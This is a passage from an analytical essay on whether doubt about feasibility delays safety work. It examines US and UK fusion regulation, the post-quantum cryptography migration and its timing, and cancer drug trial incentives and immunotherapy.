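The 2009 delay is unusually direct evidence that doubt can postpone safety work. In *Staff Requirements*, the Commission's secretary, Vietti-Cook (2009), told staff to wait until commercial deployment was more predictable, "by way of successful testing of a fusion technology", before spending significant resources on a regulatory framework. The Commission still asserted its authority over any fusion device that could affect public health.

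Researchers had studied the hazards for decades. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards lists a government safety programme in Idaho that began in the late 1970s, a major American study in 1989, a European one in 1995 and an American safety standard for fusion facilities in 1996, the year Congress's large budget cut took effect. The researchers measured how heat releases dangerous material and built computer models of accidents, and the committee still considered the old results valid in 2022.

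Doubt therefore delayed rules for commercial plants but did not stop safety research. This weakens the claim that doubt cuts safety work more than other research, though a list of studies can't show what share of the money went to safety. Much of the safety research was also done for particular machines. *Fusion Energy Regulation in the United States* (2026), a history by the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, traces the American guidance of the 1990s to plans to possibly build ITER in the United States.

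In 2019, before any laboratory had achieved fusion ignition, Congress told the NRC to write rules for advanced reactors, including fusion, by the end of 2027. The Commission asked its staff for options on fusion in 2020, and the staff presented three in January 2023. The first was to license fusion plants like fission reactors. The second was to license them under the NRC's lighter rules for "byproduct material", which cover radioactive material in hospitals, industry and particle accelerators. The third, which the staff recommended, was to use the lighter rules for low-hazard machines and reactor-style rules for more dangerous ones.

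In April 2023 the Commission unanimously chose the byproduct rules for all the fusion designs then expected. It told staff to report back if a future design presented much greater hazards (Clark, *Staff Requirements*, 2023). Congress endorsed the approach in 2024 by classing fusion machines as particle accelerators. The NRC published its proposed rule in February 2026 and closed public comments in May. Axios' *Fusion energy poised for simpler U.S. review* (2026) then reported that the final rule could come as soon as that autumn, while CATF expected it in 2027.

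States can license fusion machines in the meantime. Most have agreements with the NRC to regulate byproduct material themselves, and some have overseen small fusion experiments for more than 25 years. Tennessee's fusion rules took effect on 9 June 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations*, 2026). In August the state licensed Type One Energy to begin a project that starts with a prototype and should lead to a 400-megawatt plant. The company expects full startup by 2034 (Nuclear Newswire, *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy*, 2026). New Mexico approved a radioactive materials licence for Pacific Fusion in November (Proctor, *New Mexico Agency Backs Pacific Fusion Radioactive Materials License*, 2026).

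Britain made a similar choice earlier. In October 2021 the government proposed leaving fusion to the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive, which already oversaw fusion research, instead of the regulator for fission plants. It confirmed the decision in June 2022, six months before ignition, and Parliament put it into law in 2023.

### Who wanted rules before there was a plant?

Fusion companies pushed for rules separate from those for fission plants. In 2020 the Fusion Industry Association, the trade body that runs the funding surveys, asked American policymakers to remove fusion "explicitly and permanently" from their approach to fission plants. By September 2022 NRC staff were reporting that companies needed greater regulatory certainty to meet their goals. Developers lobbied specifically for the byproduct rules, according to POWER Magazine.

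A fusion company has good commercial reasons to want early rules. It can't estimate the cost of a plant without knowing what a licence will require, and investors may hesitate if regulators could later apply fission rules. The NRC calls its proposal a "deregulatory action" and estimates that the savings will exceed the costs by about $1.38 million.

The models in the previous section assume that precautions slow a developer down. Fusion developers wanted rules because uncertainty about what the rules would be was also slowing development. This gave them a reason to press for rules that were both early and light.

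Rivalry added to the pressure for light rules. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies told the NRC in May 2026 that either an American or a Chinese company would probably announce commercial fusion within a decade, and asked it to clarify and ease licensing. The foundation also wanted rigorous health standards and an environmental report from every applicant. American states are competing for the industry too. Tennessee's environment commissioner, who is a safety regulator, said the new rules made his state the "most responsive" to nuclear companies. These examples show that people used competition as an argument for easing the rules, but they don't prove that competition weakened them.

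### Are the rules too light?

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought the byproduct rules suited only plants with little tritium in active use (less than 10 grams, for example) and little radioactive structural material. It expected a full-scale plant to have nearly a kilogram of tritium in active use. For such plants, the byproduct rules might not require a thorough and rigorous enough design, and adding requirements one by one could produce a patchwork. The committee therefore preferred the mixed approach, and wanted staff to start immediately on criteria for deciding which plants needed stricter rules.

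Two NRC staff members also dissented when the draft rule came out in December 2024. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New NRC Draft Rule for Licensing Fusion Reactors* (2024) quotes their warning that fusion power plants could have hazards and waste "significantly beyond those of particle accelerators". Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, argued that regulators need to evaluate the reactors from design to operation, as well as the radioactive material they produce.

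The Commission replied that the lighter rules can become stricter where necessary. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-23-0001* says that requirements for emergencies, security and waste could increase with the hazard. Crowell thought that fixed criteria for moving a plant to the stricter rules would create uncertainty and might unreasonably hold back development. Regulators can also add conditions to any licence.

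Under the proposed rule, for example, a plant with less than about 2 grams of unsealed tritium would not need an emergency plan for the surrounding area. A plant with more would need one unless it could show that an accidental release would give nobody outside the site a dose above 1 rem, roughly three years' worth of natural background radiation in the United States. If a release could exceed that dose, the plant could still get a licence under the byproduct rules if it had an emergency plan.

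The reply addresses the size of the hazard better than it addresses who checks the design. CATF, which describes the lighter approach as suited to the risks, acknowledges that applicants won't have to submit comprehensive information about the machine and that reviewers won't independently confirm its design. Regulators can make the rules stricter only if they recognise that a design needs it. Even the Breakthrough Institute's *The Fusion Framework*, which supports the NRC's choice, recommends at least a simple emergency plan for every plant and objects to fixed thresholds for tracking tritium that constantly circulates through the machine.

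### Was it reasonable to wait?

The NRC could wait in 2009 because no company can legally run a fusion plant without a licence, so late rules would probably have delayed a plant rather than left the public unprotected. Early rules might also have suited the wrong machines, since companies are still pursuing several quite different designs. In 2022 the advisers said the lack of detailed designs made it hard to settle a complete framework.

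Following the 2009 order exactly would have left less time. The NRC will have taken up to seven years to go from the Commission's 2020 request to a final rule. If it had started only after ignition and taken as long, it would have finished around the end of 2029. That is well before Type One's plant in 2034, but the NRC notes that some companies have aimed for commercial deployment in the late 2020s. Congress avoided this problem by acting before the experiment succeeded. This case therefore gives little support to the claim that too little time remains after a breakthrough, even if companies meet their most ambitious dates.

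The possible misuse of neutrons is a more worrying gap. Crowell pointed out that researchers had raised the problem long before 2023, and that none of the three options his staff presented dealt with it. The Commission told staff to consider whether fusion machines needed export controls or design features to prevent misuse. In the 2026 proposal, the NRC concluded that it needed no substantial new export controls, and the Breakthrough Institute still criticises the proposal for largely omitting safeguards against making weapons material. Doubt about feasibility does not explain this gap well, because the gap has persisted after ignition and billions of dollars of new investment.

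## Quantum computing: did defenders prepare before anyone knew the machine could be built?

American regulators could wait for fusion because a company needs a licence to run a plant, but an attacker needs no licence to copy encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later with a large quantum computer. Anyone who wants those messages to stay secret has to protect them before such a machine exists. For most of the past thirty years, experts disagreed about whether it ever would exist.

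### How the machine would break encryption

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, such as single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. It would have no advantage over an ordinary computer for most tasks, but it would be much faster at factoring very large numbers. Much of the internet's security depends on such factoring being hard.

Public-key cryptography lets two computers with no prior contact agree on a secret over an open line. Each side publishes one key and keeps a matching one private. In RSA, the older system, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can factor it can work out the private key. In elliptic curve cryptography, the private key is a number *d*, and the public key is the point on a curve found by adding a known point to itself *d* times. For a 256-bit curve, the best general method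 on ordinary computers needs roughly 2^128 steps to find *d* (Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo, 2025, *Brace for impact*).

In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors numbers and computes discrete logarithms by working out how often a sequence repeats. To factor 15, for example, divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders, which are 7, 4, 13 and 1 and then repeat. Halfway through the cycle the remainder is 4, and its neighbours, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. With larger numbers, the neighbours usually share a factor with the target, which an ordinary computer can easily extract. RSA commonly uses numbers of 2048 bits, or 617 digits, and their cycles are far too long to write out. A quantum computer could put its qubits into a combination of many positions in the cycle and use interference to cancel most of the wrong answers.

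Somebody with such a machine could read intercepted traffic and forge the digital signatures that show a website or software update is genuine. The defence is post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer algorithms based on problems that no known quantum method solves efficiently. It runs on ordinary computers, so defenders can install it long before the machine exists.

Most of those defenders are outside the race (see the first section). Google is an exception, since it builds quantum computers and also runs a browser and a cloud service that need protection. The US government is in a similar position. On 22 June 2026 the White House issued one order to advance quantum computing and another to defend against it (Willrich, 2026).

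### Thirty years of shrinking doubt

Slight disturbances to qubits can ruin a calculation. Factoring a 2048-bit number takes billions of operations, so critics argued in the 1990s that errors would always spoil the answer. In 1995 and 1996, Shor and others showed how to spread the information in one "logical" qubit over many physical ones, so that the computer can detect and correct errors as it runs. Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or then proved a threshold theorem, which says that a calculation of any length can succeed if the error rate of the physical parts is below a fixed threshold. The overhead in qubits and operations grows only slowly with the calculation's length. The physicist John Preskill traces this history in *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025).

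The theorem narrowed the doubt without removing it, because it holds only if errors in different qubits are independent, or nearly so. The Israeli mathematician Gil Kalai argues that real devices will never meet the theorem's conditions. In his view, errors in interacting qubits will be correlated, and small noisy machines are too weak computationally to reach the quality that error correction needs. The philosopher Amit Hagar takes a milder position. He accepts quantum mechanics and rules nothing out, but wants researchers to test the theorem's assumptions about noise.

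In *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, written in December 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that the inner voice asking whether Kalai might be right had grown quieter with each experimental milestone, "until now it can barely be heard". That year, several kinds of hardware had carried out operations on pairs of qubits with more than 99.9 percent accuracy, around the level that error correction needs. Aaronson had trusted the basic theory for 25 years, so his doubt was mostly about timing. In July 2026, he wrote in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail* that it would be shocking if large quantum computers proved impossible, though nobody can be completely certain until one works.

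Craig Gidney, a Google researcher who produced the leading estimates for breaking RSA, was more cautious about the evidence. Replying to Aaronson's post, he pointed out that current experiments could easily have missed an unpleasant surprise. One simple memory test at Google had shown a floor of about one error in a million, which researchers attributed to events such as cosmic rays and later lowered by redesigning the chip. A fuller test in the same paper had about one error in a thousand per round, too many to reveal that floor. Gidney plans to declare victory over the sceptics when a machine makes about one error in a trillion basic logical operations. He puts the odds that some group will achieve this before 2030 at over 90 percent.

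A few theorems and many experiments gradually reduced doubt about quantum computing over three decades, though some doubt remains. This counts against the claim that doubt disappears suddenly. Current machines are also far from able to run the applications Preskill hopes for, which need billions or trillions of two-qubit operations. His list of leading machines in 2025 ranges from 98 to 448 qubits, and he put the capacity of such machines at thousands of these operations.

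### Falling estimates for machines that nobody has built

Researchers can calculate how large a machine would have to be to break a given key. The estimates have fallen steeply.

| Year of estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | RSA-2048 | 1 billion | |
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | |
| 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week |
| 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 | minutes |

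The RSA figures come from Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*, and the elliptic curve figure comes from *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026). The two most recent estimates assume superconducting qubits that make about one error in a thousand operations and interact only with their neighbours on a flat chip. Google's processors come close to that error rate but have around a hundred qubits.

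Between 2012 and 2025, the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 halved about every 16 months. The drop came mostly from better methods, because the estimates assumed much the same physical qubits throughout. The 2025 estimate, for instance, used a method that computes part of Shor's algorithm approximately. The method originally required a thousand times as many operations as earlier work, but Google's researchers cut this to twice as many. They also found a way to store idle logical qubits three times as densely. Theoretical work can therefore shorten the warning defenders get, even while the machines themselves look as far off as before.

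Two much lower estimates from 2026 assume other kinds of hardware, so they don't continue the same series. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider neutral atoms held in place by laser light. The atoms can be moved during a calculation, which allows error-correcting codes that pack in far more logical qubits than codes on a flat chip can. Breaking a 256-bit curve would take about 10,000 to 26,000 atoms, and the fastest of these designs would need roughly ten days. Breaking RSA-2048 with 11,000 to 14,000 atoms would take about a hundred times as long. These times assume that the machine can check for errors once every millisecond, but a recent experiment needed several milliseconds on a smaller system. Physicists have trapped 6,100 atoms at once but did not compute with them.

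The other estimate is for cat qubits, superconducting circuits that strongly resist one of the two main types of error. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) calculate that 22,593 of them could factor a 2048-bit number in 3.14 days. The calculation requires each qubit to go about 100 years without the error it is meant to resist, far longer than anyone has measured. If each went only an hour without that error, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits.

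Both papers come from companies developing the hardware they describe, Oratomic and Alice & Bob, which have an interest in making it look promising. Their figures show what might be enough if several separate advances work together, but give little indication of when that will happen. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues offer scenarios, under explicit assumptions about hardware, in which a machine breaks a 256-bit curve at some point between 2027 and 2033. They report that nobody had yet run Shor's algorithm from start to finish on even a toy version of such a curve.

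### When is it already too late?

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple test for defenders. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years it will take to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until somebody has a machine that can break it. Some data is in danger if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose that a company starts replacing its encryption at the beginning of 2027 and takes seven years to finish, and that a quantum computer able to break the old encryption is built nine years after the start. The company's contracts have to stay secret for five years. Five years of secrecy plus seven of replacement is 12 years, three more than the company has. Contracts it sends from 2027 through 2030 will no longer be sensitive when the machine is built, but anyone who recorded the traffic will be able to read those sent from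 2031 through 2033 while they are still sensitive. To protect every contract, the company would have to finish in four years.

A hospital on the same schedule, whose records must stay private for 25 years, is in a much worse position. While the contents are still sensitive, an eavesdropper could eventually read everything the hospital sends during the seven years of replacement. The same is true of anything recorded in the 16 years before that, which no later effort can protect.

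Signatures are different because nobody can forge one until the machine exists. For them *x* is usually zero, and the hospital would finish with two years to spare. But some devices have a verification key fixed in their hardware. If a manufacturer sells one in the last year of the replacement and it stays in use for 15 years, *x* is 15 years, as it would be for a secret that had to be kept that long.

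Mosca's inequality assumes that the machine will arrive. A defender who doubts this can combine it with the timing rule from the earlier section. For messages that somebody is copying now, protection that starts after proof that the machine can be built always comes too late, so *q* is 1. A defender who gives the machine only a 10 percent chance should therefore start protecting them now if the harm would be more than nine times the cost of protection.

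### Early design, late replacement

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public competition for post-quantum algorithms in 2016. At the time, the estimate of a billion qubits was four years old, and Aaronson was telling people that large quantum computers weren't imminent. Cryptographers submitted designs and spent years trying to break one another's. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024.

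This is strong evidence that doubt doesn't always stop safety work. Defenders did the part that takes longest to think through while the machine was still a distant possibility. That part was also fairly cheap, and cryptographers could publish it as research, so it required less confidence in the danger than most protective work does.

Putting the new algorithms into use is far more expensive, and defenders left most of it for later. Google had experimented since 2016 and switched Chrome and its internal traffic to the standard key-agreement method once it was available. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human web traffic reaching it used post-quantum key agreement. A few companies that control browsers and servers could make much of that change by themselves. But websites were still using the old signatures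 to prove their identity.

Signatures are harder to replace because organisations use the keys in many places and keep them for longer. The new signatures are also larger. One common version takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for a 3072-bit RSA signature, according to slides by NIST's Andy Regenscheid (2026). Old cryptography can stay in use long after it is known to be weak. Pappalardo and colleagues cite a 2015 scan in which 8.4 percent of the million most popular web domains still accepted 512-bit "export grade" keys, a relic of American export controls from the 1990s.

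Governments have set deadlines mostly around 2030:

- In a draft from November 2024, NIST proposed discouraging the old public-key algorithms after 2030 and forbidding them after 2035. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page still listed the document as a draft in the summer of 2026.
- GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, a survey by the mobile phone industry's trade body, gives Australia's target for a complete transition as 2030.
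- The June 2026 order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), gives American agencies until the end of 2030 to protect key agreement in their most important systems, and until the end of 2031 for signatures. It covers neither less important systems nor national security systems, which have their own rules.

The same order directs NIST to begin a trial migration of some of its own systems and finish it by the end of 2027, three years after NIST published the standards.

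In March 2026 Google set itself an earlier migration target, 2029. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* attributes this to progress in hardware, error correction and estimates of the resources needed for factoring. In this case, stronger belief that the machine could be built sped up safety work. That fits a modest version of the first claim, in which doubt delays the expensive part of protection. But doubt wasn't the only cause of delay. Most organisations could hardly install standards that did not exist before 2024, and the work would be slow and costly even for someone certain of the danger. Nobody seems to have measured the ratio of spending on migration to spending on quantum computers over time, which would settle the question.

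### Should researchers publish attack estimates?

Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break encryption can help defenders prepare, but the detailed methods behind them could also help an attacker. Aaronson compared this dilemma to the one raised by nuclear fission. Otto Frisch published his explanation of fission in a journal in 1939, but a year later he and Rudolf Peierls sent their estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb only through military channels. Aaronson expected that researchers would at some point stop publishing estimates of what it takes to break real cryptography, and added that "for all we know, that point may have been passed already".

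Google tried a compromise when disclosing its elliptic curve estimate. It consulted the US government, published the numbers of qubits and operations, and withheld the quantum circuits, the step-by-step instructions for the attack. To let outsiders check the numbers, it released a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that Google has working circuits of the stated size without revealing them. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, urged other teams to do the same.

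A better circuit lets a smaller machine run Shor's algorithm, so an attacker who learned of one could be ready years sooner. One of Aaronson's readers objected that an organisation able to build the machine could surely work out how to run the algorithm on it, which is probably true but overlooks this part of the danger. Withholding circuits also works only if other teams do the same. In October 2026 Pappalardo and colleagues published explicit logical circuits for attacks on both RSA and elliptic curves, and recommended immediate migration in the same paper. Szilard's agreement on secrecy collapsed for a similar reason in 1939.

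Secrecy would also take away the evidence that persuades slow organisations to act. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues propose a public substitute, a series of twenty elliptic curve puzzles ranging from 6 to 256 bits. As quantum computers improve, teams could solve larger puzzles, and everyone could see how close they were to the real target. But the proposal depends on teams announcing their results, and the organisations whose progress matters most may have the strongest reasons to stay silent, like the firms in Song and Zhao's model that hide a breakthrough from discouraged rivals.

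Babbush and colleagues add that quantum researchers have developed a "culture of detachment" from the consequences of this work. Researchers admire better code-breaking algorithms but treat discussing their effects as slightly taboo. This neglect can be explained without competition, because somebody else has always been responsible for the defence.

### A second reason to hurry

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for faster upgrades. The NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Eight large technology companies backed the call the same day in Anthropic's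 *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased AI models. The flaws have always been in the mathematics of the old systems and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies are withholding their methods and have brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

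None of this is evidence that a quantum computer is closer. Google's 2029 target and the June order came earlier, and the order names only quantum computers as the threat. From December 2026, though, a rise in migration could have either cause, so anyone using migration to measure belief in quantum computing would have to separate the two.

The episode also shows that protection against a quantum computer may be useful even if the machine never works. A year earlier, another of Aaronson's readers had relayed this argument as a reason to migrate no matter how sceptical one is about quantum computers. The simple timing rule would have been too pessimistic in this case, because it counts early safety work as wasted if the goal is infeasible.

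AI has also found weaknesses in some of the newer mathematics. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature that NIST had not standardised. Shortly before the December announcement, the company published a theoretical result on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's first three standards. The result has no practical effect on current systems, but Anthropic said it lowered the company's long-term confidence in lattices of that type. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that this was the ideal time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing its new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). Defenders can hedge by using an old and a new algorithm together, so that an attacker has to break both.

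### Is there enough time left?

If American agencies meet their deadlines, their most important systems will have post-quantum signatures 15 years after NIST opened its competition. If the hardware results of 2025 count as the first convincing evidence that the machine is feasible, even the latest date in Dallaire-Demers and colleagues' scenarios, 2033, would leave only eight years' warning. Had NIST waited for that evidence and taken as long over its competition, it would have published its standards in 2033, and the replacement would have begun after the attacks. The early start may have made a difficult migration possible.

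The third claim is partly right. The time left is too short to protect long-lived secrets that somebody has already recorded, and could be too short to secure signatures if the machine arrives before 2031. The evidence that competition is to blame is weaker. Investors have put large sums into quantum computing, with startups selling shares at valuations in the billions, and a faster race would bring the machine sooner. But there is no sign that rivalry has made defenders skip steps, and the company with one of the strongest quantum programmes has set itself an earlier deadline than the government has.

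Cryptocurrencies may be the hardest systems to protect if preparation starts late. No authority can order their users to upgrade, and a fast quantum computer could forge a payment in the minutes before the network records it. Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoin protected by an early type of locking script that leaves the public key exposed. Many of the owners have died or lost their private keys, so their coins can't be moved to safety however early the warning comes.

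## Cancer research: what happens to patients' safety when a doubted treatment starts to work?

Doctors find out whether a cancer drug helps by giving it to patients, so the drug can kill people while its feasibility is still in doubt, even if it never works. A quantum computer, by contrast, can expose people's messages only if it works.

"Curing cancer" is also many goals, because cancer is a group of diseases. Doctors can often cure testicular cancer even after it has spread, but they can rarely cure pancreatic cancer that has spread. For any one type, preventing it, curing it early, curing it after it has spread and adding a few months of life are separate goals, and some may be feasible while others are not. Success with one goal makes another look more feasible only if the two depend on some of the same biology.

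### Two campaigns against cancer

In 1971 President Richard Nixon called for an effort against cancer like those that had split the atom and put people on the Moon. That December he signed the National Cancer Act, which put more than $1.6 billion into research, training and a network of cancer centres. Some people expected a cure as soon as 1976, according to the historian Robin Wolfe Scheffler in Central Florida Public Media's *50 years ago this week President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act* (2021). By about 1978 critics were calling the campaign a "medical Vietnam".

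Many leading scientists had opposed the National Cancer Act from the start, partly because they thought it was too early for applied research. *Mission Possible?*, a history by the New York cancer centre Memorial Sloan Kettering, shows that the act's designers had similar doubts. Benno Schmidt, the investment banker who chaired the Senate panel behind the act, recalled that nobody knew what cancer was, and that researchers would have to understand it before they could hope to cure it.

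Federal spending on cancer research grew despite the disappointment, from $500 million in 1972 to $6.5 billion in 2021, before adjusting for inflation, according to Brawley and Goldberg's *The 50 years' war* (2021). The US cancer death rate rose through the 1970s and 1980s, but it has fallen 35 percent since 1991, as The Cancer Letter's *U.S. cancer death rate declined 35% since 1991* (2026) reports.

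The Obama administration started the Cancer Moonshot in 2016 under Vice President Joe Biden, whose son had died of brain cancer. It aimed to make ten years of progress in five, and Congress provided $1.8 billion over seven years. When Biden relaunched the programme as president in 2022, he set a goal of halving the cancer death rate in 25 years and gave a larger role to screening and prevention.

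The 2016 programme met the same objection as Nixon's. In *Moonshot Science*, Casadevall and Fang (2016) argued that such projects succeed when scientists understand the basic science and mainly have engineering left to do. The Apollo engineers could rely on Newton's physics, but cancer biology still had large gaps. Casadevall and Fang supported the programme anyway because they expected it to produce useful knowledge even if some cancers remained incurable.

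The 2022 goal was less open to this objection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cancer Moonshot* (2023), halving the death rate in 25 years would require an average fall of 2.7 percent a year. Between 2015 and 2019 the rate fell by 2.3 percent a year for men and 1.9 percent for women. A fall of 2.1 percent a year would reduce it by about 41 percent over the same period, so the goal required somewhat faster progress but not necessarily a discovery that might be impossible.

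The Cancer Moonshot's dedicated funding ended with the 2024 budget, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Funding for Cancer Moonshot nixed, but more left for grants*. The National Cancer Institute, the federal agency that ran most of the research, now describes the programme in the past tense. The Trump administration proposed cutting the institute's budget by 37.3 percent for 2026, but Congress refused. For 2027 the administration has asked for $7.35 billion, which the institute's *FY2027 NCI Congressional Justification* puts at 0.1 percent above the 2026 level. The institute now depends on stopgap funding that expires on 11 December 2026.

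As with fusion, public funding for cancer research has depended heavily on politics, and beliefs about feasibility explain little of how it has changed. For instance, CBS News' *Biden's "Cancer Moonshot" hit by Trump's cuts to research* traces the loss of Moonshot grants at Harvard and Columbia to a dispute over campus protests.

### Why companies avoid long trials

Companies may also neglect a feasible goal because proving success would take too long. To get a cancer drug approved, a company usually has to show that it helps patients live longer. That takes much longer if the patients would live for many years even without the drug.

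Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, compare two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A company paid for a 3-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had spread, while the National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had not spread.

To see whether this pattern was general, Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with the survival rates of 201 patient groups, each defined by type and stage of cancer. Patients whose cancer had spread had a five-year survival rate of about 10 percent and were eligible for nearly 12,000 trials. Patients with localised cancer had a survival rate of about 70 percent and were eligible for roughly 6,000. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials.

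Patents make the problem worse for companies. A patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually file before they start testing on patients. Suppose that a drug works with probability *p*, that it takes *t* years to reach the market, and that each year's benefits are worth δ times the previous year's. In a simplified version of the model by Budish and colleagues, the company's expected years of protected sales are worth

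*p*(δ^*t* − δ^20)/(1 − δ),

while society's expected years of use are worth

*p*δ^*t*/(1 − δ).

If δ is 0.9, lengthening the wait from 3 years to 18 divides society's value by about 5 and the company's by about 21. Doubt about feasibility can't explain that difference, because a lower *p* reduces both values in the same proportion.

Long trials might still be rare because scientists have fewer promising ideas for early-stage cancers. Budish and colleagues tested this with leukaemias and lymphomas, cancers of the blood and immune system. Regulators often accept a surrogate endpoint for these cancers, an early measure such as blood counts that stands in for survival, so trials can be short even if patients live a long time. Blood cancers had about 112 percent more trials than other cancers with similar survival rates, and among blood cancers, higher survival was not associated with fewer trials.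 Blood cancers could differ in other ways, but they had no more trials than other cancers among patients with very poor survival, whose trials are short even without a surrogate endpoint.

Companies also avoided long trials more than public funders did. Where the survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were about 9 percent fewer publicly funded trials and 13 percent fewer private ones, although the sponsor is missing from the records for about half of all trials. Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long waits. The same incentives could discourage companies from studying side effects that take decades to appear, even if they were certain that a drug worked.

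### Immunotherapy after decades of doubt

In the 1890s the New York surgeon William Coley injected cancer patients with bacteria, hoping to provoke their immune systems into attacking the tumours. Some patients improved, but other doctors couldn't reproduce his results reliably. When Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, only a few cancer researchers still hoped that immunotherapy would work.

In the 1990s the immunologist James Allison found that mice could reject their tumours when he blocked CTLA-4, a protein that restrains T cells, the immune cells that kill infected or abnormal cells. Two companies then tested CTLA-4-blocking antibodies in people. Pfizer stopped a large melanoma trial of its antibody in 2008 because patients weren't living longer. Bristol-Myers Squibb continued with its own, ipilimumab, which was already in phase III. This fits Krieger's finding that companies react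 little to a rival's failure when their own project is that advanced.

In 2010 ipilimumab became the first drug to extend the lives of patients with advanced melanoma in a large randomised trial, from about six months to ten. The researchers attributed 14 deaths among the 676 patients to the study drugs, half of them to immune reactions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ipilimumab in March 2011. In 2014 it approved the first two drugs that block PD-1, another brake on T cells, and these turned out to help treat many more types of cancer.

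The number of trials then rose steeply. *Adverse Event Reporting Quality in Cancer Clinical Trials* reviewed 123 later-stage trials of these brake-releasing drugs. Journals published 8 of them between 2010 and 2014, 61 between 2015 and 2019, and 54 in 2020 and 2021 alone. *Unraveling the synergy of radiotherapy and immune checkpoint inhibitors in NSCLC* reports that the number of trials of drugs that block PD-1 or its partner PD-L1 rose 278 percent between 2016 and 2021. *Emerging Trends in Immunotherapy for Cancer* reports 4,897 such trials under way, about 83 percent of which combine the drug with another treatment.

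The rush into this field, which researchers had long doubted, was clear but took most of a decade to build. The first approval left open whether the approach would work on other tumours, so doubt eased one cancer at a time. The claim that doubt ends suddenly therefore fits single drugs better than it fits the field.

Many of the new trials repeated one another. In China alone, more than 150 companies had registered over 657 trials of drugs that block PD-1 or PD-L1, as *A multicenter, real‐world study on effectiveness and safety* reports, and the drugs on the market differed little. Some repetition is useful, since a second drug can confirm a result or lower the price, but every trial needs patients. *A target map of clinical combination therapies in oncology* cites an estimate that nearly 600 melanoma trials were recruiting from at most 1,500 suitable patients worldwide, or fewer than three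 per trial. That estimate may be too low, but a survey cited in the same paper found that the average planned enrolment per trial fell from 429 patients in 2014 to 129 in 2019.

Smaller trials are less likely to detect rare side effects. If a side effect affects one patient in 300, a trial that gives the drug to 429 people has a 76 percent chance of seeing at least one case, while a trial that gives it to 129 has a 35 percent chance. Researchers can pool several small trials of the same drug, but that is harder when each trial combines it with something different. Competition can therefore weaken the evidence on safety even if no company cuts its safety budget, because the companies draw on the same limited supply of patients. The race models described earlier omit this effect.

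### Safety tests that companies cannot postpone

Drug companies can't leave all their safety work until a drug looks promising, because regulators make each stage of testing a condition of the next. In the United States a company must test a drug in the laboratory and usually in animals before the FDA lets it begin trials in people. *Review of the Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in the Context of Cancer Treatment* describes the usual stages after that:

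- Phase 1 gives the drug to about 15 to 50 patients, mainly to find side effects and a tolerable range of doses.
- Phase 2 tests whether it works in about 100 to 300 patients, and collects more evidence on safety.
- Phase 3 typically compares it with existing treatments in thousands of patients.

Safety work in a drug trial can protect patients even if the drug doesn't work, because a useless drug can still poison people. The simple timing rule from the earlier section was based on the opposite assumption, that safety work is wasted if the goal is infeasible. If early testing costs *c* and spares the trial's patients harm *D*, it is worth doing whenever *D* is greater than *c*, whatever the chance that the drug works. Doubt about the drug strengthens the case for caution, because the patients are less likely to get a benefit that would offset the danger.

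Cancer drug trials measure safety and benefit together, so a company can't easily stop testing one and continue testing the other. Cancer drugs therefore offer little support for the claim that doubt cuts safety work more than it cuts research. Testing in phases postpones the largest and most expensive safety tests until there is some reason for confidence, but it also limits how many people take the drug before then.

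### Deaths in the race for engineered cells

CAR-T therapy turns a patient's own T cells into a treatment. Technicians take the cells from the patient's blood and add a gene for an artificial receptor that recognises a chosen target, usually CD19. This protein is found on B cells, the immune cells that become cancerous in some leukaemias and lymphomas. The patient has chemotherapy to make room for the engineered cells, which doctors then return to the blood.

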